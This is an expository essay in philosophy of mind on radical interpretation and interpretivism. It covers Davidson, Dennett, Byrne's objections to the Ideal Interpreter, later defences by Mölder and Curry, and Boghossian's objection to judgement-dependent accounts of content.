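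Another of Davidson's reasons for thinking that people must be right about a good deal is that mistakes about a thing require a background of true beliefs about it. A man can wrongly believe that the earth is flat only if his belief is about the earth. If he also thinks that it is small enough to hold in one hand, that it grows on trees and that nobody has ever stood on it, we begin to doubt that he is thinking about the earth.

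A creature's beliefs might be utterly unlike the interpreter's. Davidson concluded in 1973 that if we can't interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent, and largely true by our standards, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs or saying anything. This seems right as a claim about reasons, but it doesn't follow that the creature has no beliefs, since the fault could lie with the interpreter. Davidson went on to draw conclusions about minds themselves from what a successful interpreter has to assume. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* lists two: that correct attributions of belief must respect norms of coherence and rationality, and that only creatures in communication with others can think.

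So far the interpreter has found out what Kurt means and believes, but Ruth's intention to resign is neither a meaning nor a belief. The method can cover intentions if the interpreter has more evidence. In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross describes the interpreter's evidence as what sentences the speaker holds true, "or prefers true", in what circumstances. Such preferences are a guide to the speaker's desires. Davidson had argued in 1963 that an action is intentional if a desire and a belief that give the agent a reason for it also cause it. For instance, someone puts sage in a stew intentionally if she does it because she wants to improve the taste and thinks that sage will do so. An interpreter who knew what Ruth wanted and believed would therefore know a lot about what she intended.

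David Lewis, who wrote his own "Radical Interpretation" in 1974, thought Davidson had attended too much to language and too little to the mind. Lewis wanted the interpreter to settle the subject's beliefs and desires first, by finding those that would give the subject good reasons for his behaviour. Only then would the interpreter assign meanings to the subject's sentences, assuming that he usually asserts what he takes to be true. Davidson thought that neither the attitudes nor the meanings could be settled first. Ruth's case supports Davidson, at least for intentions as specific as hers. Whether she intended to resign or to complain, she would begin by asking to see her manager, so an interpreter who had to settle her intention before understanding any of her words would have little evidence of which she intended.

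### Several theories that fit equally well

The interpreter may do everything right and still find more than one theory that fits. Her first theory might have these axioms:

"Rome" refers to Rome.

Cities in Italy satisfy "is a city in Italy".

A second theory might replace both of them:

"Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome.

Areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy satisfy "is a city in Italy".

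Take the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". On the first theory, it is true if Rome is an Italian city, and false otherwise. On the second, it is true if the area 100 miles south of Rome lies 100 miles south of some Italian city, and false otherwise. Either both conditions hold or neither does. If the interpreter makes matching changes to every other name and predicate, nothing a speaker says or does will favour one theory over the other, and the second theory's perversity is not evidence against it.

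Quine concluded from examples like this that there is no fact of the matter about what words refer to or what sentences mean. Davidson accepted the examples but not the conclusion. He compared choosing a theory to choosing between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The fact that a room can be at both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't make temperature unreal, or require a hidden fact about which number is the true one.

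The comparison is more exact than it looks. One can convert Celsius readings into Fahrenheit by a rule:

F = 1.8 × C + 32

Davidson held that meaning is what stays the same across all the theories that fit a speaker. It is a pattern in what he says and does, and each theory describes the whole pattern in its own way. Temperature scales are similar. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. 20 is twice 10, but 68 is not twice 50, so that ratio isn't a fact about the weather. But the step from the second temperature to the third is twice the step from the first to the second on both scales (20 and 10 degrees Celsius, 36 and 18 Fahrenheit), so this relation is real. An interpreter has to keep to one theory throughout, just as one has to keep to one scale when comparing temperatures.

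The comparison with a choice of scale works well for "Rome", but less well for a second kind of indeterminacy, which is harder to accept. If someone calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can say that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Her sentence "That emerald is blue" is true on the first interpretation and false on the second. Davidson thought that either would do, as long as the interpreter stuck to it. More evidence will often decide the matter, since we can ask her about grass and the sky. If she calls grass "blue" as well, she probably means green, and if she goes wrong only with emeralds, she probably has a mistaken belief about them. But the evidence could stay evenly balanced in some cases, and then Davidson has to say that whether she is mistaken depends on the interpreter's choice of theory.

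The speaker might protest that she knows what she means by "blue". Searle, Blackburn and Glock have each raised this kind of objection to Quine, arguing that if meanings are indeterminate, people don't know what they mean. Davidson could answer with the same comparison. To choose between theories, an interpreter has to match the speaker's words with the interpreter's own, as someone with a Fahrenheit thermometer has to convert a Celsius reading. The speaker is already using her own words, so she has nothing to convert.

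A different worry is that too many theories fit the interpreter's evidence, including some that are plainly wrong. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the radical interpreter cannot reach her goal with the limited data Davidson allows her. Davidson could reply that if two theories fit all possible evidence equally well, there is no real difference between them. This reply works only if there is nothing more to meaning than what an interpreter could find out.

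### "All there is to learn"

Davidson makes that claim in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", published in a 1986 collection. He writes that what a "fully informed interpreter" could know about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn; the same goes for what the speaker believes". The paper is mainly about scepticism about the external world, which Davidson wants to answer by showing that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. He argues that meaning and belief are open to public view, so we may learn what beliefs are by asking how an interpreter would identify them. She does so largely by looking at what causes a speaker to hold his sentences true. If rain regularly causes Kurt to accept "Es regnet", then in the simplest cases she will interpret the sentence as being about rain, so she can't find that he is usually wrong about the weather.

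If a "fully informed" interpreter already knew the speaker's meanings and beliefs, Davidson's sentence would be trivially true. Byrne points out that Davidson means the radical interpreter, who doesn't start with this information. According to William Child, whom Hossein Khani quotes, a fully informed interpreter in favourable circumstances knows only what the subject would do and say in various situations. Byrne also rejects a weaker reading, on which some of a speaker's beliefs might be impossible to discover and not be among the things there are to learn. He says the rest of the paper assumes that the interpreter could know them all.

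Even if an interpreter can find out everything a speaker means and believes, it does not follow that she helps make it so, just as a detective could discover every fact about a burglary without having committed it. Davidson uses a further step to get from how an interpreter works to what meaning and belief are. Ludwig explains that Davidson took radical interpretation to represent, in some suitable sense, the position of any speaker with respect to any other. This allowed him to argue that whatever an interpreter must assume to succeed is part of the nature of what she is studying. If she must assume that speakers are mostly rational, then being mostly rational is part of what it is to be a speaker.

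Davidson's readers disagree about whether this also means that the interpreter's judgement settles what a person means. The step itself is open to doubt. An astronomer may have to assume that the light reaching her telescope has not been systematically distorted, but that assumption is no part of what it is to be a star. Davidson needs language to differ from stars in this respect, and his reason for thinking it does is that language is essentially public. Children learn to speak by observing how other people use words in surroundings they share, and if no observer could discover a word's meaning, nobody could have learned it or passed it on. This is a strong argument about words, but how well it applies to thoughts depends on how closely thoughts and words are connected.

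### Why speakers are usually right about themselves

Davidson's approach seems to make Ruth's knowledge of her own mind hard to explain, because she knows what she means and intends without the long study of her behaviour that an interpreter needs. Davidson took this up in "First Person Authority", which he read at a conference in Biel in 1983 and published the following year. He asked why people presume that she is right about what she herself believes, hopes or intends, but not about what other people do. He didn't think it enough to say that she speaks of herself without relying on evidence, since in most matters we give less credit to people who have no evidence.

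Davidson used the sentence "Wagner died happy" as an example. Suppose he says this to a listener, and both know that he holds the sentence true and understands it. Davidson then knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because she may be wrong about what he means by the words. On this argument, his authority about his belief comes from his authority about what his words mean.

The listener will probably assume that he uses "happy" as she does. But this is a hypothesis, and later evidence might count against it. Perhaps he calls people "happy" when they are rich. When Davidson himself tries to say what his sentence means, he can do no better than this:

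"Wagner died happy", as I use it, is true ↔ Wagner died happy

A listener who makes the same statement in her own words, to say what the speaker means, may be wrong. The speaker can't be wrong in that way because, if he uses "happy" to mean rich, he does so on both sides of the statement.

This shows that the speaker and the listener are in different positions, but it may look like a trick. On her first day, Kurt's interpreter could say that "Es regnet" is true if and only if es regnet without knowing what it means. Davidson therefore needs to explain why the speaker, unlike someone merely repeating sounds, can't in general be misusing his words. He develops his explanation further in "Knowing One's Own Mind", his 1986 presidential address to a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, published in 1987.

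The address deals with a problem Hilary Putnam had raised. On an imagined planet otherwise just like the earth, the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Ruth's double on that planet also calls the liquid "water". Ruth's word refers to one liquid and her double's to another, although neither woman can tell the liquids apart. Davidson thinks Ruth can know what she means without first investigating her surroundings, even if what she means depends on them in this way. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a condition of the skin. A thought can likewise owe its content to something outside the thinker and still be hers.

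On Davidson's account, Ruth knows the content because whatever she regularly applies her words to gives those words their meaning and her thoughts their content. An interpreter can sensibly wonder whether he has matched Ruth's words with the right things, but Ruth can't sensibly wonder whether she is generally applying them to the right things, because nothing would count as her regularly misapplying them. She can still make slips of the tongue, and she may be wrong about how other people use a word. But if she had no stable use of her own, there would be nothing for anyone to interpret. An interpreter must therefore presume that speakers know what they mean.

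### Knowing the words and knowing the state

Wright wants an explanation of self-knowledge to cover more. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000), from a volume he edited with Barry Smith and Cynthia Macdonald, contrasts a person's thoughts and feelings with her height, location and date of birth. To find out any of the last three, she has to investigate in the same way as anyone else, but her opinions about her own mind are mostly what Wright calls groundless and authoritative.

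By this standard Davidson has explained only part of what needs explaining. His argument assumes that the speaker *knows* he holds "Wagner died happy" true. But holding a sentence true is itself a state of mind. The listener has to learn of it by observing the speaker, and Davidson doesn't explain how the speaker knows of it without observing himself. The same gap appears in Ruth's case. On Sunday evening she wondered whether she really intended to resign or had only been enjoying the thought of it. Knowing what "I intend to resign" means didn't answer her question. Wright's account is designed to address this point by letting her own judgement help to settle which of the two it was.

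A follower of Davidson might answer by extending charity to what Ruth says about herself. If her statements beginning "I intend" had no connection with what she went on to do, an interpreter would conclude that she meant something else by "intend", perhaps "would quite like". So she must be right about her intentions most of the time. But this doesn't show that she has special authority about them. Charity also requires that Kurt be right about the rain most of the time, and his neighbours know as much about the rain as he does.

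A better reply is that Ruth's sincere statements about herself are part of what an interpreter has to make sense of. On Davidson's view, what she intends depends on which interpretation best fits everything she does and would do, including making those statements. So when she says "I intend to resign", her saying it helps determine whether she intends to. A colleague who says that Ruth intends to resign adds nothing to her behaviour, just as Kurt adds nothing to the rain by saying that it is raining. Ruth's word therefore has a weight that nobody else's has, but she can still be wrong, because the rest of what she does may outweigh it.

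The reply brings Davidson close to Wright, who also lets later conduct overturn what a person says about herself. But on this reply, her statement is one consideration among many, whereas Wright thinks her judgement settles the matter unless something counts against it. The reply also explains why an interpreter should listen to Ruth more easily than it explains how Ruth can know her own mind before she has spoken.

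## The Ideal Interpreter: Dennett's view, Byrne's objections and later defences

Philosophers have attacked and defended *interpretivism*, the view that an interpreter's judgement settles what a person means and thinks, whether or not Davidson held it. In its pure form, interpretivism implies that a person has exactly the beliefs, desires and intentions that an ideally placed interpreter would attribute to her, starting with no information about her thoughts.

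Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, came to a version of this view by asking how people predict what things will do.

### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to know its next move. She could study its program and work out which move it will produce, provided nothing breaks down. Dennett calls this the *design stance*. She could also take the *physical stance* and trace the currents through the machine. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a computer won't work because it is full of flood water.

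Even in 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for either method to be practical. An opponent did better to treat the computer as a rational player. She could ask what goals and what information about the board it had, work out which move would serve those goals best, and expect it to make that move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. The name comes from "intentionality", the philosophers' word for being about something, and the stance covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. At this point Dennett did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. He wrote that the predictions would be the same whether one called its information "beliefs" or something else.

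Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, originally a lecture of 1979, made a bolder claim. People use the intentional stance on each other all the time. They work out which beliefs and desires someone ought to have in her situation, and they expect her to act rationally on them. As a rule, they credit her with every truth that matters to her and that her experience has put within her reach. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. Someone may believe a falsehood because, as he rightly believes, Jones told him so and Jones is clever. Dennett holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way. With S for anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, he claims:

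S believes that p ↔ p is one of S's beliefs on the most predictive interpretation of S

Dennett himself called this claim "perverse". One worry is that it makes everything a believer. Someone could explain why the lectern in his lecture room stayed put by saying that it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. With people, the intentional stance allows predictions that nobody could make in practice by any other method.

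A thermostat is a harder case than the lectern. One could credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to other devices, so little about it makes these "beliefs" about heat. Suppose that engineers let it recognise shivering people, learn some geography and buy its own fuel. Fewer interpretations would fit it with each addition, until only one was workable. Dennett says that it would then have beliefs about heat.

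Robert Nozick also objected that sufficiently intelligent Martians could predict everything people do from physics alone, without treating them as believers. This suggests that people are believers only relative to observers no cleverer than they are. Dennett imagines the Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicting every movement of his fingers. Countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. Dennett accepts that if two interpretations predict someone's behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right.

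This answer makes it less clear what the interpreter contributes. If the success of an interpretation is objective, a belief might belong to the best interpretation of Ruth even if nobody would ever attribute it to her. But Dennett also says that one can discern beliefs only by adopting the stance. Byrne classes him as an interpretivist because Dennett never tries to remove the interpreter from his theory.

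### Minds that depend on matter without reducing to it

Interpretivism attracts people who think that minds depend on the physical world but doubt that anyone could define "belief" in physical terms. A reductive theory might say that to believe that snow is white is to be disposed to produce the words "snow is white". A defender of that theory could mention an interpreter who knows about these dispositions, but the interpreter would be unnecessary, since the dispositions alone would determine what the person believes. On interpretivism, the interpreter's judgement is essential to the account, and that judgement is itself a state of mind.

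The mental *supervenes* on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Byrne points out that interpretivism would explain why it does. If two people and their surroundings were physically identical, an interpreter would surely interpret them alike. Since interpretivism holds that people have just the beliefs she would attribute to them, the two would have the same beliefs. Where the evidence permits two interpretations, it might be objected that she could choose a different one for each person. Byrne answers that she should then say of each that it is indeterminate what he believes, which still treats them alike. He offers the argument on the interpretivists' behalf and does not attribute it to Dennett or Davidson.

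Interpretivism also doesn't have to be a form of behaviourism. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls using a vast list of what a typical human would do in any circumstances. Peacocke thinks this body has no thoughts, however human its behaviour. Byrne isn't sure, but he says an interpretivist who agreed with Peacocke could let the interpreter know about the computer. She could not also know what the Martians intend, because she would then be starting with facts about thoughts. Byrne thinks their intentions make no difference, since the same computer could be small enough to fit inside the skull.

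### Byrne's biconditional and his two interpreters

To test the view, Byrne states it as a biconditional, limiting it to beliefs for simplicity. In essence, it is this:

x believes that p ↔ an Ideal Interpreter who had the right information about x would be inclined to judge that x believes that p

An interpretivist holds that every biconditional of this form can be known a priori. The interpreter is an idealised human being, and "the right information" must not include what x believes. Byrne compares the view with a moral theory on which a state of affairs is good if and only if an idealised impartial observer would judge it good. Both theories allow that ordinary people can be mistaken, since their judgements may differ from the ideal judge's.

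On Wright's account, best judgements help to determine the facts. Byrne requires only that a judgement-dependent account make judgement and fact coincide a priori, and he sees no reason to treat either as more basic. His objections therefore also threaten the stronger view, because the interpreter's judgements can't determine what everyone believes if she misses some beliefs.

Byrne thinks that Dennett and Davidson have different interpreters in mind. He takes Dennett's to be the *Homely Interpreter*. She uses people's everyday methods, whatever they are, but she never misapplies them, never loses concentration and makes no mistakes about non-mental facts. If ordinary people think that sweating or reddening ears are relevant, she knows about those too. She must be able to see and hear the person, perhaps through hidden cameras, because everyday methods don't work on a bare physical description.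 Byrne compares using them that way to judging whether a painting is beautiful from only a list of the patches of colour on the canvas.

Davidson's Radical Interpreter works more like a scientist in an unknown country. Byrne grants Davidson that someone could write down all the data the interpreter needs, so that she could stay in her laboratory and never meet Kurt.

### Believers who escape the interpreter

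Byrne's first objection applies only to the Homely Interpreter. Interpretivists claim to know their biconditionals a priori, so a single conceivable counterexample, however fanciful, is enough to refute them. Byrne imagines a believer who emits rays that confuse any Homely Interpreter nearby, so that she fails to discover much of what he believes. Interpreting him as he would have been without the rays would not help if it is a law of nature in his world that certain beliefs produce them, because without the rays he would then have had different beliefs, or none.

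Other believers might be invisible, or too small for any microscope to show, or so large that an observer only sees small parts of them. An interpretivist could give the Homely Interpreter astonishing powers of perception. But if believers can have such powers, one of them might use his to conclude, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter did observe him, he would notice and give up that belief, so no Homely Interpreter could discover that he had it.

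This last case resembles the chameleon that turns green when someone switches on the light, and Wright's device for the chameleon can be applied here too. The revised claim would be that if there were an Ideal Interpreter informed about x, then x would believe that p if and only if she would be disposed to attribute that belief to him. This covers only what he would believe while she was interpreting him. Byrne objects that the revision leaves open what people believe when nobody is interpreting them, which is most of the time, and that it does not deal with the believer with the rays, who would mislead any interpreter present.

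### The rabbit in the grass

The most damaging objection uses an ordinary case. You are walking alone through a forest, thinking about a book by Quine, when you glimpse a rabbit sitting still in tall grass. You believe there is a rabbit ahead, but you have seen many rabbits, so you don't stop or turn your head, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it.

An interpreter who knew all your actual movements would have no evidence of this belief, because you would have moved in the same way if you had not noticed the rabbit. She would be undecided at best, and if she later heard you say sincerely that you saw no rabbits, she would conclude that you never had the belief. But you certainly had it. If you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, and you were helpful and disliked rabbits, you would have told him where to look.

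Looking inside your head might not help the interpreter. It might find an image of the rabbit on your retina, and even a light bulb in your brain, marked "rabbit", that lit up at the right moment. Byrne allows that this might in fact guarantee that you had the belief. But nobody could know by reflection alone that these discoveries would reveal what you believe, and if we could define beliefs in terms of light bulbs, we wouldn't need the interpreter.

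The Ideal Interpreter therefore needs to know what you would have done in other circumstances. Byrne sees two difficulties in giving her this knowledge. If it includes what you would have believed in those circumstances, she is given information about beliefs without having to work it out, and it is often harder to find out what someone would have believed than what he does believe. If it covers only sounds and movements, she no longer resembles an ordinary person using the intentional stance or an anthropologist visiting a strange tribe, since neither has a huge stock of facts about what people would have done that nobody could gather from what they actually do. Byrne suspects that any argument for interpretivism must start from one of these two figures, and if so, such arguments fail.

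An interpretivist could accept the change. William Child's fully informed interpreter already has this kind of knowledge, and idealising her that far involves no contradiction. But the change weakens the case for interpretivism, which seemed plausible partly because people do find out what others think by watching and listening. Their success doesn't show that someone with a very different kind of evidence must succeed every time.

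### A language nobody can learn

Byrne's remaining objection is that the interpreter may not understand her subject's language. If she knows it from the start, she has been given facts about the subject's mind. If she doesn't, Dennett needs to show that the Homely Interpreter could always learn it. Byrne doubts that even an idealised version of himself, set down in China with only everyday methods of interpretation, would be certain to learn Chinese.

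Davidson is in a better position, since the Radical Interpreter is someone who learns languages from scratch. Byrne looks for an argument that she must always succeed, and he reconstructs one from a passage in which Davidson says that language is essentially public:

1. If someone speaks a language, other people must be able to know that she speaks it and what its sentences mean.
2. Their reasons for thinking that they understand her rest ultimately on observation.
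3. What they observe is behaviour.
4. So any language can be learnt by observing someone who speaks it.

Byrne questions whether people observe only behaviour, if that means sounds, movements and which sentences a speaker holds true. They also see someone reaching for the salt, or hear her say that it is raining. But his main criticism is that the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises require that other people can understand the language, but those people might never have had to learn it. Human beings do learn their languages, but that is an empirical fact. The conclusion is also too weak for Davidson's purpose. A language might be learnable from a talkative speaker but not from a taciturn one, and an interpreter who studied only the taciturn speaker would then miss many of his beliefs.

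Byrne adds in a footnote that the Ideal Interpreter is an idealised *human*. If no human could interpret the language of some alien species, interpretivism seems to imply that its speakers have no beliefs. Davidson had argued that such a language is impossible, but Byrne thinks parts of Davidson's argument could be used to support the opposite conclusion.

### If the interpreter only has to be right

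In nearly all of these cases the interpreter misses a belief. She seldom attributes one that the person doesn't have. Byrne therefore tries a weaker thesis, on which her judgement is sufficient for a belief but not necessary:

An Ideal Interpreter who had the right information about x would be inclined to judge that x believes that p → x believes that p

This thesis allows the interpreter's report to be incomplete, so the forgotten rabbit is not a counterexample. But everything in her report must be true, and Byrne argues that she can't guarantee that either. Suppose a man looks at a cup on a table in good light, says that there is a cup there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He surely believes that there is a cup on the table. Yet he might think that someone is tricking him with an illusion, and be playing along to hide that he has noticed. To rule this out, the interpreter must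 know what he would have done in other situations, which is the knowledge she lacked in the forest. She could rarely attribute a belief to anyone if she first had to rule out every such possibility.

Byrne finds it hard to refute a still weaker version, on which the Ideal Interpreter's verdict is sufficient only for x to have a mind at all. This version, which he compares with the Turing test, would not show anyone what Ruth intends.

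Interpretivists usually reject Descartes's picture of the mind as an inner stage that its owner sees perfectly. Byrne remarks that they still assume the mind can be seen perfectly, but by other people as well as its owner.

### Mölder: an interpreter who need not be ideal

Bruno Mölder, an Estonian philosopher, defends interpretivism without an Ideal Interpreter. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and "Canonical" Ascriptions*, sets out the central definition from Mölder's book *Mind Ascribed* (2010). To ascribe a belief to someone is to say that she has it. For beliefs, the definition amounts to:

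X believes that p ↔ the belief that p is canonically ascribable to X

An ascription is *canonical* if it comes close to the greatest possible coherence with the evidence and would not need revision if someone actually made it. The evidence consists of the person's other ascribable states of mind, her behaviour, the features of her surroundings that affect her, and her background, which includes her dispositions and how she understands her language. People can make mistaken ascriptions, because they often ascribe beliefs on too little evidence.

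This standard handles the rabbit more easily than Byrne's biconditional does, because your disposition to tell the hunter about it is part of the evidence whether or not anyone observes it. The difficulty about language is also smaller, since the evidence includes what a speaker understands by her words. But Mölder gets these results by allowing the kind of information that Byrne excluded. Mölder (2018) writes in *Mind Re-ascribed* that he doesn't think interpretation could proceed from behaviour and surroundings without considering other states of mind. Byrne grants that a view of this kind would not be trivial. It is less ambitious, though, because it explains each belief partly by reference to others and never starts from facts outside the mind.

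Mölder avoids the Ideal Interpreter because he thinks that if only an omniscient judge could make canonical ascriptions, people would always be wrong about each other's minds and their own. Jackman objects that this doesn't follow, because an ordinary ascription could be correct by agreeing with the ideal one, even if the person who made it had less evidence. Similarly, on one popular reading of the philosopher C. S. Peirce, a belief is true if people would hold it at the ideal end of inquiry, and people who haven't reached that point can still have true beliefs. Mölder replies that any agreement between ordinary and ideal ascriptions would be a lucky accident. This seems too pessimistic. If Ruth has written her letter of resignation and told everyone why, her friends have good evidence of what she intends, so their agreement with an omniscient judge would hardly be an accident.

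Jackman has a better argument for Mölder's conclusion. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could write down complete rules for being rational. If they are right, there may be no fact about which interpretation makes the *most* sense of someone, so even an omniscient interpreter might have no unique verdict. Mölder's standard requires only interpretations that are good enough, and he allows that a person has all the states that the various canonical ascriptions attribute to her. He has welcomed Jackman's argument as a further reason against the ideal standard.

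### Posłajko's dilemma and Curry's answer

Krzysztof Posłajko has turned Byrne's criticisms into a dilemma: either the interpreter is ideal and has no connection with the people who actually interpret one another, or beliefs depend on the judgements of actual people, which can then never be wrong. He doubts that Mölder's retreat from actual to possible ascriptions helps, because it leaves unclear in what sense beliefs still depend on interpretation.

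Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, thinks the dilemma overlooks a distinction between an interpreter's idea of what a belief is and her judgement that somebody has it. His example is George, who pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him condemn factory farming, sees him refuse meat, and concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her *model* of a person with this belief is someone who avoids burgers even when alone and sincerely condemns factory farms. George doesn't fit this model, but Nadia thinks he does because he has deceived her about what he is usually like.

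On Curry's view, to have a belief is to fit such a model well enough. Some actual interpreter must have the model, but nobody has to use it to judge that the person has the belief. This also explains the rabbit example. People think of someone who believes there is a rabbit ahead as someone who would, among other things, mention it to a hunter who asked. You fitted that description as you walked past. So Curry combines interpretivism with *dispositionalism*, the view that having a belief is a matter of how one is disposed to act, think and feel.

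The combination gives up a central part of the third-personal account, because Nadia's judgement no longer settles what George believes. His dispositions and her concept of the belief together settle it. This also raises the question of whose concept counts. Curry accepts that models vary between cultures, and perhaps between individuals, so George might fit one colleague's model of an ethical vegetarian and not another's. Mölder faces a similar question, because on his view what people can ascribe depends on their everyday psychology. He imagines a community that explains behaviour by states of the soul, and recommends whichever psychology allows people to make more canonical ascriptions. Curry's short paper contains no answer of this kind.

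Some philosophers object that creatures must have had beliefs before any of them could interpret others. Curry replies that we apply a modern model to these early creatures when we imagine them. If we set the model aside, he says, we can equally well imagine that they had only dispositions, and that some patterns of these became beliefs once interpretation began.

Posłajko has since objected that dispositionalism does better without interpretivism, because if George's dispositions are what matter, there is no need to add anybody's model of them. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, answers that something must determine which dispositions together make up one belief. If people's models don't determine this, he argues, dispositionalists will have to rely on something below the surface, such as the inner workings that scientific psychology discovers, which would make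 theirs a different theory.

Posłajko himself holds that people often speak truly when they attribute beliefs, but that beliefs are not natural kinds and don't cause anything. Mölder, in *Belief*, agrees with nearly all of this, but still holds that interpretation plays a part in what it takes to have a belief. Posłajko's theory is simpler because it gives interpretation no such role.

### Lewis and Ball: interpretation without a judge

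David Lewis's version of radical interpretation differs from Davidson's in the problem it addresses as well as in the order of work. In a sentence that Byrne quotes, Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", where "these facts" are what a man called Karl believes, wants and means. He was not asking how anyone could find them out. His answer also relies on charity and rationality, but as principles that connect the facts about Karl's behaviour and circumstances with the facts about his beliefs and desires. An imaginary interpreter is only a convenient way of describing that connection.

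Byrne's three objections therefore don't affect Lewis's view, which doesn't depend on whether rays would confuse an observer, whether anyone could discover that you saw the rabbit, or whether a human could learn the language. But Lewis offers no a priori guarantee that other people can find out what someone thinks, and that guarantee was the most distinctive part of interpretivism.

Ball (2022), in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, sides with Lewis on this point. Suppose there were creatures like us but with the eyes of bees, which can see ultraviolet light. An interpreter who could use only what ordinary people can observe would miss their beliefs about ultraviolet colours, so she clearly ought to be allowed to use some optics. But once she may use scientific knowledge, Ball sees no principled way to exclude any other fact, so what interpreters can find out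 does not limit what people think.

The interpreter's interests may matter, even if the limits of her knowledge don't. Lewis thought that words and thoughts tend to be about the more natural features of the world, and ultimately those that physics describes. This might help rule out the perverse scheme on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome. But people mostly talk about things that physics does not single out. Noam Chomsky pointed out that they call what is in the sea "water" but refuse to call tea "water", although seawater contains far more of other chemicals than tea does. This usage seems to depend on what people care about.

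If that means what the *interpreter* cares about, the result is relativism. Robert Williams objects that it would be bizarre if what each person believed depended on somebody else's projects, and that the account would also be circular. Ball takes the worry about relativism seriously. A human interpreting a lion should surely be guided by what matters to the lion.

Ball's solution, developed from a suggestion by John Hawthorne, uses an interest that all interpreters share. Anyone who is interested in whether it is raining is interested in whether it is *true* that it is raining. Any interpreter can therefore appropriately describe thoughts by the conditions under which they would be true, rather than by physical properties. Because every agent has this interest, it doesn't make the correct interpretation relative to anyone. Ball holds that finding out what someone thinks requires the interpreter's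 point of view, which a purely physical investigation couldn't replace. But he allows that the physical facts may still determine everything the person thinks, without anyone's judgement being needed to settle it.

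## Can judgements settle content if judgements already have content?

Wright holds that Ruth's own judgement settles what she intends, while interpretivists hold that someone else's judgement does. But a judgement is also a mental state with content. When Ruth judges that she intends to resign, something must make that the content of her judgement. Boghossian argued in 1989 that no judgement-dependent account of content can overcome this problem.

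In Boghossian's reconstruction, Wright argues by elimination that facts about content must depend on judgement. Wright holds that people could keep track of independent facts only by looking inward or by inference, and that they know the contents of their own minds by neither. Boghossian suspects that there are other possibilities, but he leaves them aside because he thinks the conclusion could not be right, whatever the argument for it.

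### Boghossian's objection

His reasoning comes to this:

1. If facts about content are judgement-dependent, then judgements made under good conditions settle them.
2. A judgement can settle that Ruth intends to resign only if it is the judgement *that she intends to resign*, and so only if it has that content.
3. That a judgement has a certain content is itself a fact about content.
4. A judgement can't settle this fact about itself, because it must already have its content if it is to settle anything.
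5. So whenever a judgement settles a fact about content, there is another fact about content that it does not settle.

The difficulty doesn't arise for fashion or colour. When the people whose judgements determine fashion judge that a hat is fashionable, their judgement has content, but that is a fact about their minds, not about what is in fashion. Similarly, the judgement that a book is red isn't itself coloured. The difficulty does arise for belief, because the judgement that Ruth believes it will rain is itself a belief, or something very like one, so it belongs to the class of facts that such judgements are supposed to settle.

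Boghossian applies Wright's independence test to the judgement itself as well as to the conditions under which someone makes it. This goes beyond what Wright had said, but it seems fair, because the content a judgement already has can settle in advance what the person means or intends, just as a condition can.

Wright (2012), in *Replies Part II*, considers whether a further judgement could settle the content of the first, and concedes that Boghossian has found a real problem. Ruth's judgement that she intends to resign would get its content from her judgement that she judges this, which would get its content from a third judgement, and so on forever. If Wright stops the series somewhere, he makes an unexplained exception, and he still has to say what fixes the content of the judgement where he stops and how Ruth knows that content. He adds that it doesn't help to claim that judgement settles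 only part of the truth about the mind. The judgements that help settle facts about colour are a different kind of fact from colours, whereas these judgements are the same kind of fact as the ones they are meant to settle.

### An account of intention alone

Boghossian's argument is about content in general, whereas Wright's provisional equation is about intention, and the judgement that Ruth intends to resign is not itself an intention. If Wright takes the contents of judgements as given, his account is no more circular than one that explains what is fashionable by people's opinions about clothes. Speaks points out in his notes that Boghossian has no argument for extending the result from belief to every other state of mind, though Speaks would find it odd if belief were a special case.

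The restricted account is consistent, but it explains less than one might have hoped. When Ruth intends to resign, she has an intention, and it is an intention to *resign*. Her judgement may well settle whether she has the intention, which is what she was asking herself on Sunday. But her question already contained the idea of resigning, and her answer would have contained it too, whichever way she decided. The intention gets its content from the judgement, and the account does not explain how the judgement got that content.

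That is a serious loss if the account is meant to answer Kripke's sceptic. Ruth judges that by "plus" she means addition. The sceptic asks what makes this a judgement about addition rather than quus, since someone who had always used "addition" for quus would have expressed her judgement in the same words. Replying that the contents of judgements are given assumes what the sceptic disputes. The landowner's case is no better, because it is now his judgement that covers endlessly many trespassers in advance, and Kripke would find this just as mysterious.

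Wright has a partial defence. In *Replies Part I* he repeats that Ruth can answer the challenge as stated by citing what she knows of her own intentions, and that the real issue is how she can know them so directly. On this view the account was meant to explain self-knowledge, not where content comes from.

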